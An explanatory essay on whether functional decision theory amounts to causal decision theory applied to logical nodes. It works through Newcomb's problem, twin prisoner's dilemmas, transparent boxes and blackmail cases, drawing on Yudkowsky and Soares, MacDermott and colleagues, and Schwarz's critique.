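# Is functional decision theory just causal decision theory on logical nodes?

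## The two theories and the claim that they are one

Decision theory studies how an agent with certain beliefs and preferences ought to choose among the actions open to her. Most decision theorists agree that she should choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the action's possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each outcome if she takes the action. They disagree about how to interpret that "if". An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) considers what her act would bring about, while one who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) considers what she would expect on learning that she had done it.

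In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third way of reading the "if". They treat a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function, the agent's decision function, which takes beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of that function would give the best outcome.

Some readers see FDT as just CDT with a logical fact in place of the physical act. A CDT agent imagines setting her physical act and works out what follows. An FDT agent does the same with a logical fact, the output of her decision function. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) gives the most careful version of this view, proposing to think of FDT "as a version of CDT with two key differences".

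### Newcomb's problem

The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time has already set the contents of box B and left. She put in $1,000,000 if she expected the agent to take only box B, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both.

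| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Yet nearly everyone who takes only box B gets $1,000,000, while nearly everyone who takes both gets $1,000. CDT agents take both boxes, while EDT and FDT agents take only box B, though for different reasons.

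### Conditioning and intervening

In a causal graph, each node stands for a variable and each arrow for a direct influence of one variable on another. Yudkowsky and Soares draw such a graph for a CDT agent facing Newcomb's problem. Arrows run from the agent's predisposition, her settled tendency to take one box or two, to her act and to the prediction. Another arrow runs from the prediction to the contents of box B, and both the contents and the act have arrows to the outcome. No arrow joins the act and the prediction, but they match 99% of the time because the predisposition influences both.

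When an EDT agent conditions on one-boxing, she treats it as news. She discards every possibility in which she takes two boxes and looks at what is left. Box B is full in 99% of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Her act is evidence about her predisposition, and so about the prediction, which is why she takes one box.

To intervene on an act is to set it directly. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the operation its usual notation, do(ACT = one-box), and a procedure: fix the value of ACT, delete every arrow that runs into ACT, recompute everything downstream, and leave the rest unchanged. The outcome is downstream of the act but the contents of box B are not, so the agent's initial probability that the box is full stays the same whichever act she sets. The only difference between her options is then the extra $1,000.

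Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, explains that conditioning on an act gives the average result among the people who choose it, while intervening gives the average result if an outside force made everyone choose it. MacDermott and colleagues describe how a trial could in principle measure the interventional average by randomly assigning people to take one box or two. The experimenters would have to be outside the system so that the predictor could not foresee the assignments. A predictor who did foresee them would fill the boxes to match, which would restore the correlation between people's acts and the boxes' contents.

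In symbols, Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT like this:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

P is the agent's probability distribution over the variables in her model, and G is the causal graph. ACT is the variable for her physical act, and *a* is an available action. OBS is the variable for her observations, and *x* is what she has actually observed. V is the utility of the outcome, E(V | …) is the expected value of V given what follows the bar, and argmaxₐ picks out the action that maximizes it. Under this formula, the agent considers setting her act to each option in turn, given what she has observed, and chooses the one with the highest expected utility. Replacing the "do" with conditioning on the act gives the formula for EDT.

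### Subjunctive dependence

An FDT agent also cuts some correlations when she imagines acting otherwise, but she keeps some that a CDT agent would cut. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation she preserves "subjunctive dependence". Their example is two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees one show 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, though not certain, because a cosmic ray might have struck one of the circuits. No signal passes between the calculators, but they compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviours subjunctively depend on that function.

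Yudkowsky and Soares argue that two calculators would agree even without a common cause such as the history shared by calculators on Earth. Their example is a pair of calculators on different sides of the universe, one made by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares's 2020 account of FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*, describes such systems as having identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons".

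Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows. What she writes depends on the output causally, and also subjunctively, because if the output had been different, she would have written something different. (She only copies the output, so she fits the definition by shared function only loosely. The example relies on the counterfactual.) Coincidence does not qualify as subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

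The predictor in Newcomb's problem resembles the far-off calculator. She has an accurate model of the agent and predicts whatever the model does. Her occasional errors weaken the link between her prediction and the agent's decision but don't remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast her with the lesion in another standard problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but the lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Smokers die of cancer more often in that world, but the lesion does not model anybody's decision. So when an FDT agent imagines smoking, she holds her risk of cancer fixed, as a CDT agent does, and she smokes. On the standard treatment, an EDT agent abstains. The case supports the idea that FDT belongs with the causal theories.

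### The formula for FDT

With that relation in hand, Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT as follows:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Most of the symbols keep their meanings, but P now has to include variables for the results of mathematical functions. For example, a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048 should have most of its probability on 7336. G has arrows for logical and mathematical dependence as well as for causal influence. The FDT(P, G, x) inside the "do" is one of the mathematical variables, and stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure given her beliefs P, her graph G and her observation *x*. In Newcomb's problem it lies upstream of both the act and the prediction, so an agent who sets it to "one box" changes both.

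The same expression means different things on the two sides of the equation, so the equation is not circular, although it looks it. On the left, the expression is the action the agent finally outputs. On the right, where Yudkowsky and Soares underline the letters to mark the difference, it is a variable in the agent's model. A model can contain a variable without containing its value. Before doing the sum, anyone can write down "6288 + 1048" and conclude that two good calculators will agree on the answer. Similarly, an agent can have a full description of her decision procedure before she has finished running it.

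Another oddity is that the variable's name refers to the model that contains it. To make this possible, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which shows how to construct data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves. The agent can then try each candidate value of the variable, compare the expected utilities and return the best action, which is the value she did not know when she began. All but one of the values she tries are logically impossible, just as it is impossible for 6288 + 1048 to equal 3159, and there is no settled theory of how to reason from such suppositions.

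The "do" in this formula is partly a stopgap. Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT needs an operator, which they write "true", that takes a logical sentence and updates P to represent the scenario in which the sentence holds. They did not know how to define one, so they assumed that the agent already has a suitable graph and reused Pearl's operator. Their footnote mentions that some functional decision theorists hope to condition on logical facts instead, which would give "an evidential version of FDT". Wei Dai, who published a related theory on LessWrong in 2009, still suspects that the finished theory might rest on an improved EDT, according to the forum's wiki page *Causal Decision Theory*. FDT's likeness to CDT therefore comes from the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares printed, and a different operator could remove it.

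### How close the authors put FDT to CDT

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two formulas and name two differences. First, a CDT agent intervenes on her physical act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision procedure. Second, a CDT agent who sees *x* conditions on it, so her calculation excludes worlds in which she would have seen something else. The FDT formula has no "OBS = x". An FDT agent uses *x* to select the node on which she intervenes, FDT(P, G, x) rather than FDT(P, G, y), and still counts worlds in which she would have seen *y*. This second difference doesn't show in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where she has nothing to observe, but it does when both boxes are transparent.

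They call FDT "a cousin of CDT" and describe its criterion as "similar in form to CDT", but they also say that the adjustments needed to get from one to the other "are not small". They base the relationship on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from conditions on an agent's preferences and beliefs but leaves open how she should think about what would happen if she acted. They argue that FDT and CDT differ only in their answer to that question. CDT, EDT and FDT all give the same answer when every correlation between the act and the rest of the world comes from the act's effects.

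MacDermott and colleagues also count two differences, but not the same two. In their account, a CDT agent chooses a single action and uses a physical notion of causality, while an FDT agent chooses a decision rule, which fixes how her decision responds to what she sees, and uses a logical notion of causality. Their formula for FDT also has no term for observations, and they trace some of the theory's advice to that omission. Together, the two lists contain three distinct changes from CDT. The intervention is upstream of the act, the arrows out of the new node may be logical, and observations no longer rule out worlds. The phrase "CDT on logical nodes" covers the first two changes but not the third.

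Intervening upstream of the act does not by itself require logical nodes. Sjölander's graph for Newcomb's problem has an ordinary variable for the agent's decision theory, with causal arrows to her act and to the prediction. He likens it to the FDT variable of Levinstein and Soares, and uses it to ask which theory a policy-maker would do best to spread through a population. Under his assumptions, a theory whose followers take one box does better than CDT if switching to it from CDT lowers the chance of a two-box prediction by more than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is one in a thousand with the usual sums.

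The LessWrong page comes closest to endorsing the claim outright. It describes FDT as "explicitly a causal decision theory in this sense", meaning that FDT intervenes as CDT does, but at a different point, and counts only downstream consequences. It also warns against calling FDT a variant of CDT because this will understandably confuse people, since the two theories recommend different actions in problems about which most advocates of CDT have strong opinions.

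### Schwarz's referee report

A stronger form of the claim is that FDT is literally a kind of CDT. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raised this idea and argued against it when he refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. He published parts of his report in a 2018 blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*.

His argument depends on what one means by CDT, since the version with graphs and interventions is only one of several. Hitchcock, in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, credits Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour with proposing in 1994 that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions. Schwarz, who does not favor this version, suggests in another post, *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, that repairing its problems leads more or less back to the older theories of David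 Lewis and Brian Skyrms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a still older formulation by Robert Stalnaker, who proposed in 1972 that outcomes be weighted by the probability that, if I were to do A, S would be the case. The formula does not mention causes. It yields two-boxing because Stalnaker's followers hold that the act could not change the prediction, so if the agent were to take one box, its contents would be what they already are. Brian Hedden has even suggested renaming CDT "counterfactual decision theory".

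Schwarz writes that in much of their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares appear to accept this definition of expected utility and to dispute only which conditionals are true. They seem to recommend one-boxing because, if you were to one-box, you would get a million. If they mean that, he says, they should present FDT as a special case of CDT as Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Sobel and Joyce conceive it. They would also need to argue for their view of the conditionals. Suppose the box in front of you is in fact empty. By the normal rules of English, if you took it and left the other, you would get an empty box.

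Schwarz then argues that this reading cannot be right. In a blackmail problem, an FDT agent refuses to pay because agents who refuse are less likely to receive the threat. She therefore counts in favour of refusing a scenario in which no threat arrives and she refuses nothing. A theory that evaluates refusing by what would happen if she refused cannot count that scenario, because it is trivially true that if she were to refuse, she would refuse. Schwarz notes that elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky and Soares make clear that the agent is to suppose a certain output of FDT and not a certain act. He advised them to drop every claim about what would happen if the act were performed, and to define the expected utility of an act A by supposing that FDT outputs A in the given problem.

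That repair counts against the family resemblance that Yudkowsky and Soares find in Joyce's theorem. The theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent under a supposition. Schwarz thinks that supposing a mathematical falsehood makes them incoherent, so he doubts that the theorem applies to FDT. The blackmail case conflicts with the theorem more plainly, because if we suppose that FDT recommends refusing, the agent most likely never gets the chance to refuse.

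## Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma: changing the node

In Newcomb's problem, the CDT agent and the FDT agent use nearly the same graph. The CDT agent's graph has a node for her predisposition, which the FDT agent's graph replaces with a node for the output of her decision function, with arrows to the act and to the prediction. The agents differ in which node they set.

When the CDT agent sets ACT to "one box", her probability p that box B is full doesn't change, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000p. When she sets ACT to "both boxes", she has a chance p of $1,001,000 and a chance 1 − p of $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000. That is $1,000 more for any value of p, so she takes both boxes. The predictor can follow this argument too, so it leaves box B empty.

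The FDT agent sets the output of her function to "one box" and follows the arrows out of that node. Her act becomes one-boxing, the predictor foresees this with probability 99%, and so box B is full with probability 99%. The expected payout is $990,000. When she sets the output to "both boxes", she has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, or $11,000 on average. She takes one box. (An EDT agent reaches the same two figures by conditioning. Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for her one-boxing, apparently a slip.)

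The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance for the FDT agent to one-box. If she is right with probability r, the agent compares $1,000,000r for one-boxing with $1,000,000(1 − r) + $1,000 for two-boxing, and one-boxes whenever r is above 0.5005. The CDT agent's comparison doesn't include r.

An obvious objection is that an FDT agent who has done this calculation should take both boxes, since she is now almost certain that she will one-box and therefore 99% certain that box B is full. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she can only consider taking both by supposing that her function has a different output, in which case the predictor's model of her would have had that output too. She refuses to imagine her act changing while her function's output stays the same, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 when the sum is 7336. She can reason this way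 without believing that a signal travels back in time.

They infer that CDT agents also reason from impossible suppositions. Schwarz denies this. He writes that when we ask what would happen if you took one box, we are considering a scenario in which your decision function outputs one-boxing, so the function changes along with the act while the contents of the box stay the same. That seems right for a predictor who errs 1% of the time, since the supposition only requires the predictor to make one of those errors. It is more awkward when the predictor is perfect. A CDT agent who takes both boxes and gets $1,000 will then say that she would have got nothing had she taken one box, which describes a case where a perfect predictor was wrong.

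Whether dominance favors two-boxing depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold the prediction fixed, two-boxing yields $1,000 more in every case. If we hold fixed the match between prediction and act, one-boxing yields more. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that every method of constructing hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, so the dominance argument for two-boxing just restates CDT's method.

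### Twins in separate rooms

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and her psychological twin must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Both know that they reason in the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. David Lewis showed in 1979 that this has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place.

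The CDT agent's calculation is the same in the twin prisoner's dilemma. *Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes a causal graph of the twins in which no causal path leads from one act to the other, so intervening on the left twin's act does not change the right twin's. If p is the probability that the other twin cooperates, cooperating is worth $1,000,000p and defecting is worth $1,000 more. Both twins therefore defect, and each gets $1,000.

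An FDT agent sets the output of the function that both twins compute. Both acts are downstream of that output, so she compares $1,000,000 for mutual cooperation with $1,000 for mutual defection, and cooperates. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a CDT agent intervenes on the token, her own act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the type, the function's output wherever the function runs.

Schwarz would get cooperation by changing the agent's preferences, without adding a new node. Suppose she cares about her twin's payoff as much as her own. If the twin cooperates, their total is $2,000,000 if she cooperates and $1,001,000 if she defects. If the twin defects, the totals are $1,001,000 and $2,000. A CDT agent with those preferences therefore cooperates. She still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks that two-boxing is correct and that such situations practically never arise.

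The change of node also removes an instability in CDT. Levinstein and Soares's "Cheating Death in Damascus" discusses a problem in which Death, who predicts everyone's movements perfectly, tells an agent in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost equivalent to $1,000. She values survival at $1,000,000. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice, so whichever city she expects to be in, she prefers the other. Under a procedure that Joyce endorses, she can settle at a 50.05% probability of staying, where the two options look equally good to her, but Death still finds her. An FDT agent treats Death's prediction as depending on her decision, so she concludes that she will die in either city and stays in Damascus to save the $1,000.

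Yudkowsky and Soares then let the CDT agent pay $1 for a truly random coin, whose outcome Death cannot foresee. She turns it down because she calculates that each city already gives her about an even chance of survival, even though she believes she will certainly die. Yudkowsky and Soares call this wildly irrational. Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists would not agree that CDT gets such cases wrong.

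### Why the new rule is not EDT

An EDT agent would also one-box and cooperate in the problems so far. The smoking lesion is the usual way to separate her from an FDT agent. A CDT agent can reuse her Newcomb graph for it by relabeling the predisposition as the lesion, the prediction as cancer, and an empty box as death. An FDT agent can't, because her Newcomb graph has an arrow from her function's output to the prediction, and no arrow should run from the output to cancer.

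The full calculation is more complicated, because agents with and without the lesion have different preferences and therefore run different decision functions, and the agent cannot tell which one she runs. If p is the probability that she has the lesion, then p is also the probability that her act is determined by the function of agents who like smoking. Smoking is worth $1,000 to those agents, so it gains her p × $1,000 in expectation, and she smokes.

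Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. Among EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation that deters them wouldn't exist. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a simpler test, the cosmic ray problem, in which an agent may take $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If an EDT agent believes that she almost always takes the $1, then taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray has hit her, so she takes the $1. CDT and FDT agents ignore that correlation and take the $100.

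The choice of node may matter more here than the choice between conditioning and intervening. MacDermott and colleagues describe an evidential agent who conditions on her decision rule rather than her act. She would also take the $100, because having a rule of taking it is not evidence of cosmic rays. They think this theory is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers doubt are well-defined, such as the smoking lesion.

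### Timeless decision theory

The idea of intervening on a computation is older than the name FDT. In *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), Yudkowsky presented his theory (TDT) as "an extension of causal decision networks" that represents the decision-maker as a computational process that may be correlated with others. A TDT agent one-boxes, cooperates in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and gives the causal answer in Solomon's problem, which has the same structure as the smoking lesion.

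*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post by Yudkowsky, summarizes the theory in one sentence, which begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement" and goes on to include every other instance and simulation of that computation. In the longer version, the agent draws a causal graph that has nodes for the unknown outputs of known computations. It conditions on the known starting state of its own computation, to screen off whatever influenced how the decision came about, and then computes counterfactuals by surgery on the node for its computation's output.

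*Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, another post, uses an example to explain why TDT needs surgery even when the node is a logical fact. An agent can choose among actions A1, A2 and so on, each worth the number in its name. She evaluates A7 and correctly gets 7. Then she considers A6: "I maximize utility, and I know that an option worth 7 is available. So if I choose A6, it must be worth at least 7." The inference is sound, but A6 is worth 6. If she sets her choice by surgery, she cuts the link between the choice and what she knows about her own motives, so she can no longer make this inference. The post gives this as the reason why TDT is "a causality-based decision theory".

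This is good evidence that TDT is related to CDT. TDT took its method for evaluating options from causal graphs, for a reason unrelated to Newcomb's problem. But descriptions of TDT differ. Yudkowsky calls it an extension of causal networks in his abstract, while Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, shows that CDT and EDT fail on such problems and then introduces TDT as a new form of decision algorithm.

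### Which node should the agent set?

The LessWrong post *Decision theory* says in its full title that Pearl's graphs leave "at least three alternatives" for what an agent might do with them. According to the post, if the agent sets her act, the programmer has to give her a probability for the prediction that is independent of what she actually chooses. This probability is the p in the CDT calculation.

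A simple repair is to keep the act as the node and draw an arrow from it to the prediction. The CDT agent then one-boxes without changing her formula. MacDermott and colleagues draw this arrow in one graph of Newcomb's problem, but that graph only records correlations, and they deny that the arrow is causal. In Pearl's graphs an arrow means physical influence, and the predictor left before the agent chose. If the story did include backward causation, an ordinary CDT agent would one-box and nobody would need FDT.

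One can instead look for a physical node further upstream. Yudkowsky and Soares recount a thought experiment from the TDT paper in which a CDT agent is offered two binding commitments, one to one-box, which takes effect before the prediction, and one not to smoke, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. She readily accepts the first and declines the second, because early enough she can influence the predictor by ordinary causal means, but she can never influence the lesion.

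Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tried to justify one-boxing "within the confines of causal decision theory", though he grants that the intuition in favour of two-boxing is overwhelming. He proposes replacing the ordinary model of a decision with a "reflexive" one, which also represents how the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause her act. If the predictor worked from the same state of mind that leads to the act, that state causes both the prediction and the act. Spohn also applies the method to the toxin puzzle, where a person earns a prize for intending today to drink an unpleasant toxin tomorrow, whether or not she drinks it. But an intention is worth forming only if it still governs the act when the time comes, so the method doesn't help an agent who can intend to take one box and then take two.

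Schwarz doesn't see why the FDT agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood, when she could more simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This is contingent, since there could be agents who choose A, whether or not they follow FDT. He guesses that Yudkowsky and Soares want to hold fixed the agent's certainty that she follows FDT, and complains that they don't explain why.

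MacDermott and colleagues define the upstream node precisely. In their "mechanised" graphs, every ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the mechanism behind the prediction depends on that rule, so an agent who sets the rule changes both her act and the prediction. These relations are all physical, and experimenters could in principle measure the rule's effects by randomly assigning people rules instead of acts.

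The twins are where physical nodes run into trouble. In their version, the two agents have identical source code, which compiles into a policy for each of them. If setting my policy means changing the physical result of my own compilation, my twin's policy stays as it was, and I defect. If it means changing how the code compiles in every case, her policy changes with mine, and I cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues call the second kind of graph "logical-causal". Their results for the two problems are as follows:

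| What the agent sets | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Her act, in a physical graph (CDT) | Both boxes | Defect |
| Her decision rule, in a physical graph | One box | Defect |
| Her act, in a logical-causal graph | One box | Cooperate |
| Her decision rule, in a logical-causal graph (FDT) | One box | Cooperate |

The theory in the third row is the closest to a literal "CDT on logical nodes". The agent sets her act and conditions on her observations, as in CDT, but in a graph where choosing the act logically affects the rule. MacDermott and colleagues knew of no earlier version of this theory in the literature. It agrees with FDT on both problems, so changing the graph is enough to get FDT's answers here.

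Setting the source code, a physical common cause of both policies, would also change what both twins do. But the agent would then be asking what would happen if she and her twin had been running some other program, which her deliberation doesn't decide. Twins also need not have a common source. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species that independently develop and adopt the same decision theory. The two species share no code to edit, and only the logical node connects them.

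Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant, FDT′, that tries to avoid impossible suppositions in a similar way. An agent who follows it asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. She goes through a list of functions, works out how well she would do with each, and copies the best. Her actual function d, which does the searching, is not on the list. They reject the variant because Newcomb's predictor predicts d. If the agent imagines running some function f while the predictor still models d, the prediction doesn't change. To change it, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like f, which again means supposing something impossible about d.

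I think this argument is stronger for the twins than for Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent supposes that she had been running f all along, the predictor would have examined f and predicted accordingly, much as in the physical graph with a decision rule. This involves nothing impossible. But a causally separate twin would still be running d, so the argument holds in that case.

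### Two things called CDT

Whether FDT is a version of CDT depends on what "CDT" means. It can mean a formula like Stalnaker's, which weighs outcomes by their probability on the supposition that the agent chose a given option. In a related debate, Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that some supposed problems for CDT are really problems for our theories of subjunctive supposition. One could say the same of Newcomb's problem, keeping the formula but disputing what would be in the box if the agent made a given choice. FDT may then count as CDT, although Schwarz remarks that "causal" would be a poor label for a theory whose conditionals don't track causal dependence. He credits John Collins with essentially the same point.

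"Causal decision theory" can also stand for the thesis that only an act's causal influence should count in its favour. MacDermott and colleagues' slogan for CDT is "Choose the action with the best causal effect", and they suggest that its greatest appeal is how bizarre it seems to choose an action for any other reason. FDT is not CDT in this sense, because an FDT agent cooperates with a twin she cannot affect and counts the twin's cooperation as a reason to do so. Spohn wants to keep the thesis, so he needs the agent's state of mind to be a cause.

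Even someone who means only the formula must still argue for the suppositions. In the case of Schwarz's empty box, they must explain why we should believe that if you took only that box, you would find a million dollars in it. Schwarz takes this to be a question about what an English sentence means, so the fact that one-boxers tend to get rich doesn't answer it. He allows, crediting Terry Horgan, that a very reliable predictor can make a "backtracking" reading available, on which we reason from the act back to whatever must have led to it. But the ordinary reading is still available, and it becomes more salient as the predictor gets less reliable.

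Schwarz's own repair avoids the dispute by having the agent suppose an output of FDT rather than an act, but the agent then no longer uses Stalnaker's version of the formula.

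## Transparent boxes and blackmail: changing how observations count

CDT and FDT also treat observations differently. This starts to matter in Gary Drescher's variant of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is still right 99% of the time, puts $1,000,000 in box B if she expects the agent to take only box B on seeing both boxes full. Suppose the agent sees two full boxes.

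A CDT agent conditions on what she sees. If she sees that box B is full, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 and taking only box B gets her $1,000,000, so she takes both. An EDT agent calculates the same payoffs, because her choice is no longer evidence about the contents of a box she can see into. The predictor can follow this reasoning, so both kinds of agent will nearly always find box B empty.

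### Changing only the node

Imagine an agent who changes the node and nothing else. She sets the output of her decision function, as an FDT agent does, and conditions on her observation, as a CDT agent does. If F(full) stands for her function's output when she sees a full box, her formula is:

argmaxₐ E(V | do(F(full) = a), OBS = full)

Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss this hybrid, but their graph and probabilities are enough to work out what she does. She first supposes that F(full) is "both boxes". The predictor foresees this with probability 99%, in which case box B is empty. But the agent can see that it is full, so she discards those possibilities and keeps the 1% in which the predictor made a mistake. In all of them she gets $1,001,000. When she supposes that F(full) is "one box", she again discards the possibilities in which box B is empty, and gets $1,000,000 in the rest. So she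 takes both boxes. (If the predictor were perfect, she couldn't finish the calculation, because supposing "both boxes" would leave no possibility in which box B is full.)

The hybrid agent still takes one box when box B is opaque, and still cooperates with her twin. She is the most literal case of CDT on a logical node, but she diverges from FDT as soon as she can observe something, such as the contents of box B.

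An FDT agent does not condition on what she sees. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw box B empty. If she sets F(full) to "one box", she has a 99% chance of a full box and $1,000,000. In the other 1% of cases, box B is empty and F(empty) determines her act, so she gets $1,000 with probability q. If she sets F(full) to "both boxes", she has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of an empty box.

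| Agent who sees a full box | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both boxes |
| Hybrid | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Both boxes |
| FDT | $990,000 + $10q | $10,010 + $990q | One box |

The printed calculation has two flaws. Yudkowsky and Soares say the agent maximizes an expression that includes "OBS = full", which would make it the hybrid's formula, but they don't use that term in their working. They also print the fixed part of the two-box total as "$110,00", but the sum is $10,010.

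When the FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that she would probably be looking at an empty box, even while she is looking at a full one.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Many people find one-boxing absurd here. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which the same choice looks sensible. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. The agent values her life at $1,000,000.

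Once in the city, a CDT agent gains nothing by paying, and for an EDT agent, paying would only be evidence that she has less money. Both can foresee this, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them behind. The hybrid agent conditions on being in the city, so she wouldn't pay either. An FDT agent would pay, so the driver gives her the ride.

As in the transparent boxes problem, the driver confers a benefit worth $1,000,000 if she predicts that the agent will then give up $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares ask why some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes, and suggest that the framing misleads them. One story makes the money in the box vivid, the other makes death vivid, and refusing to pay the driver also betrays someone who saved your life. The betrayal may help their opponents, though. A CDT agent who would give up more than $1,000 to avoid betraying the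 driver also pays, and in that case the intuition in favor of paying is not evidence for FDT.

### Blackmail

In "mechanical blackmail", a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it, so she starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. The program sends the agent a letter when it starts.

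An agent who has received the letter loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses. CDT and EDT agents pay, and so does the hybrid, who discards every possibility in which no letter came. The FDT agent compares her average loss from paying and from refusing before she takes the letter into account. Suppose the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. If the agent's function outputs "pay", she always gets the letter and loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", she gets the letter 0.09% of the time and then loses $1,000,000, for an average loss of $900. She therefore refuses, even though the letter shows that she is one of the few refusers who will lose $1,000,000.

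The two costs are equal at an error rate of 0.1%, and she pays if the rate is higher. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she pays at 0.011%, but at that rate refusing would cost only $110 on average. They probably meant 0.11%, where refusing costs $1,100.

The hybrid differs from both CDT and FDT in another letter problem. An agent has heard a rumor that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A perfect predictor, who knows whether the rumor is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't. Paying has no effect on termites, so CDT and FDT agents refuse. An EDT agent pays, because paying would be a sign that her house is sound. The hybrid agent also pays. When she supposes that her output is "pay" and then conditions on having the letter, only possibilities with a sound house remain, whereas supposing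 "refuse" leaves only those with termites. So combining a logical node with ordinary conditioning can produce the mistake that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to EDT.

They also point out that CDT and FDT agents would explain their refusals differently. An FDT agent whose house has termites says that if she had paid, the letter would never have come. A CDT agent says that she would still have received it and lost another $1,000.

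### Rating an act by cases in which nobody performs it

In the mechanical blackmail problem, the FDT agent calculates that refusing loses $900 on average. In 99.91% of the possibilities included in that average, no letter arrives, so she has nothing to refuse. This is why Schwarz denies that FDT is a form of CDT.

The transparent boxes give an even odder example. If q is 0, the agent would take only box B on seeing it empty, so she takes only one box in 99% of the possibilities she uses to rate taking both.

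An obvious reply is that she is rating an output of her function, not a bodily act. "F(letter) = refuse" can hold whether or not a letter arrives, just as a calculator can be set up to answer 7336 to a sum nobody types in. Schwarz himself recommended this wording, and it does remove the oddity, because the thing she is rating now holds in every possibility she counts.

But the reply doesn't explain why she should ignore the letter. The hybrid agent also rates outputs, yet she pays, so the refusal comes from leaving out the observation, which needs its own defense. In Schwarz's version of the case, paying $1 once would save you from ruin, and you are certain never to face such a choice again. He thinks refusing would be insane: "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

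The LessWrong user dxu answered that you can't assume you are the real you, because if you would refuse, the person reading the letter is most likely a hypothetical version of you in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. He might have less reason to be sure if the blackmailer ran detailed simulations of people, but that is not part of the description of either the mechanical blackmail problem or his own version.

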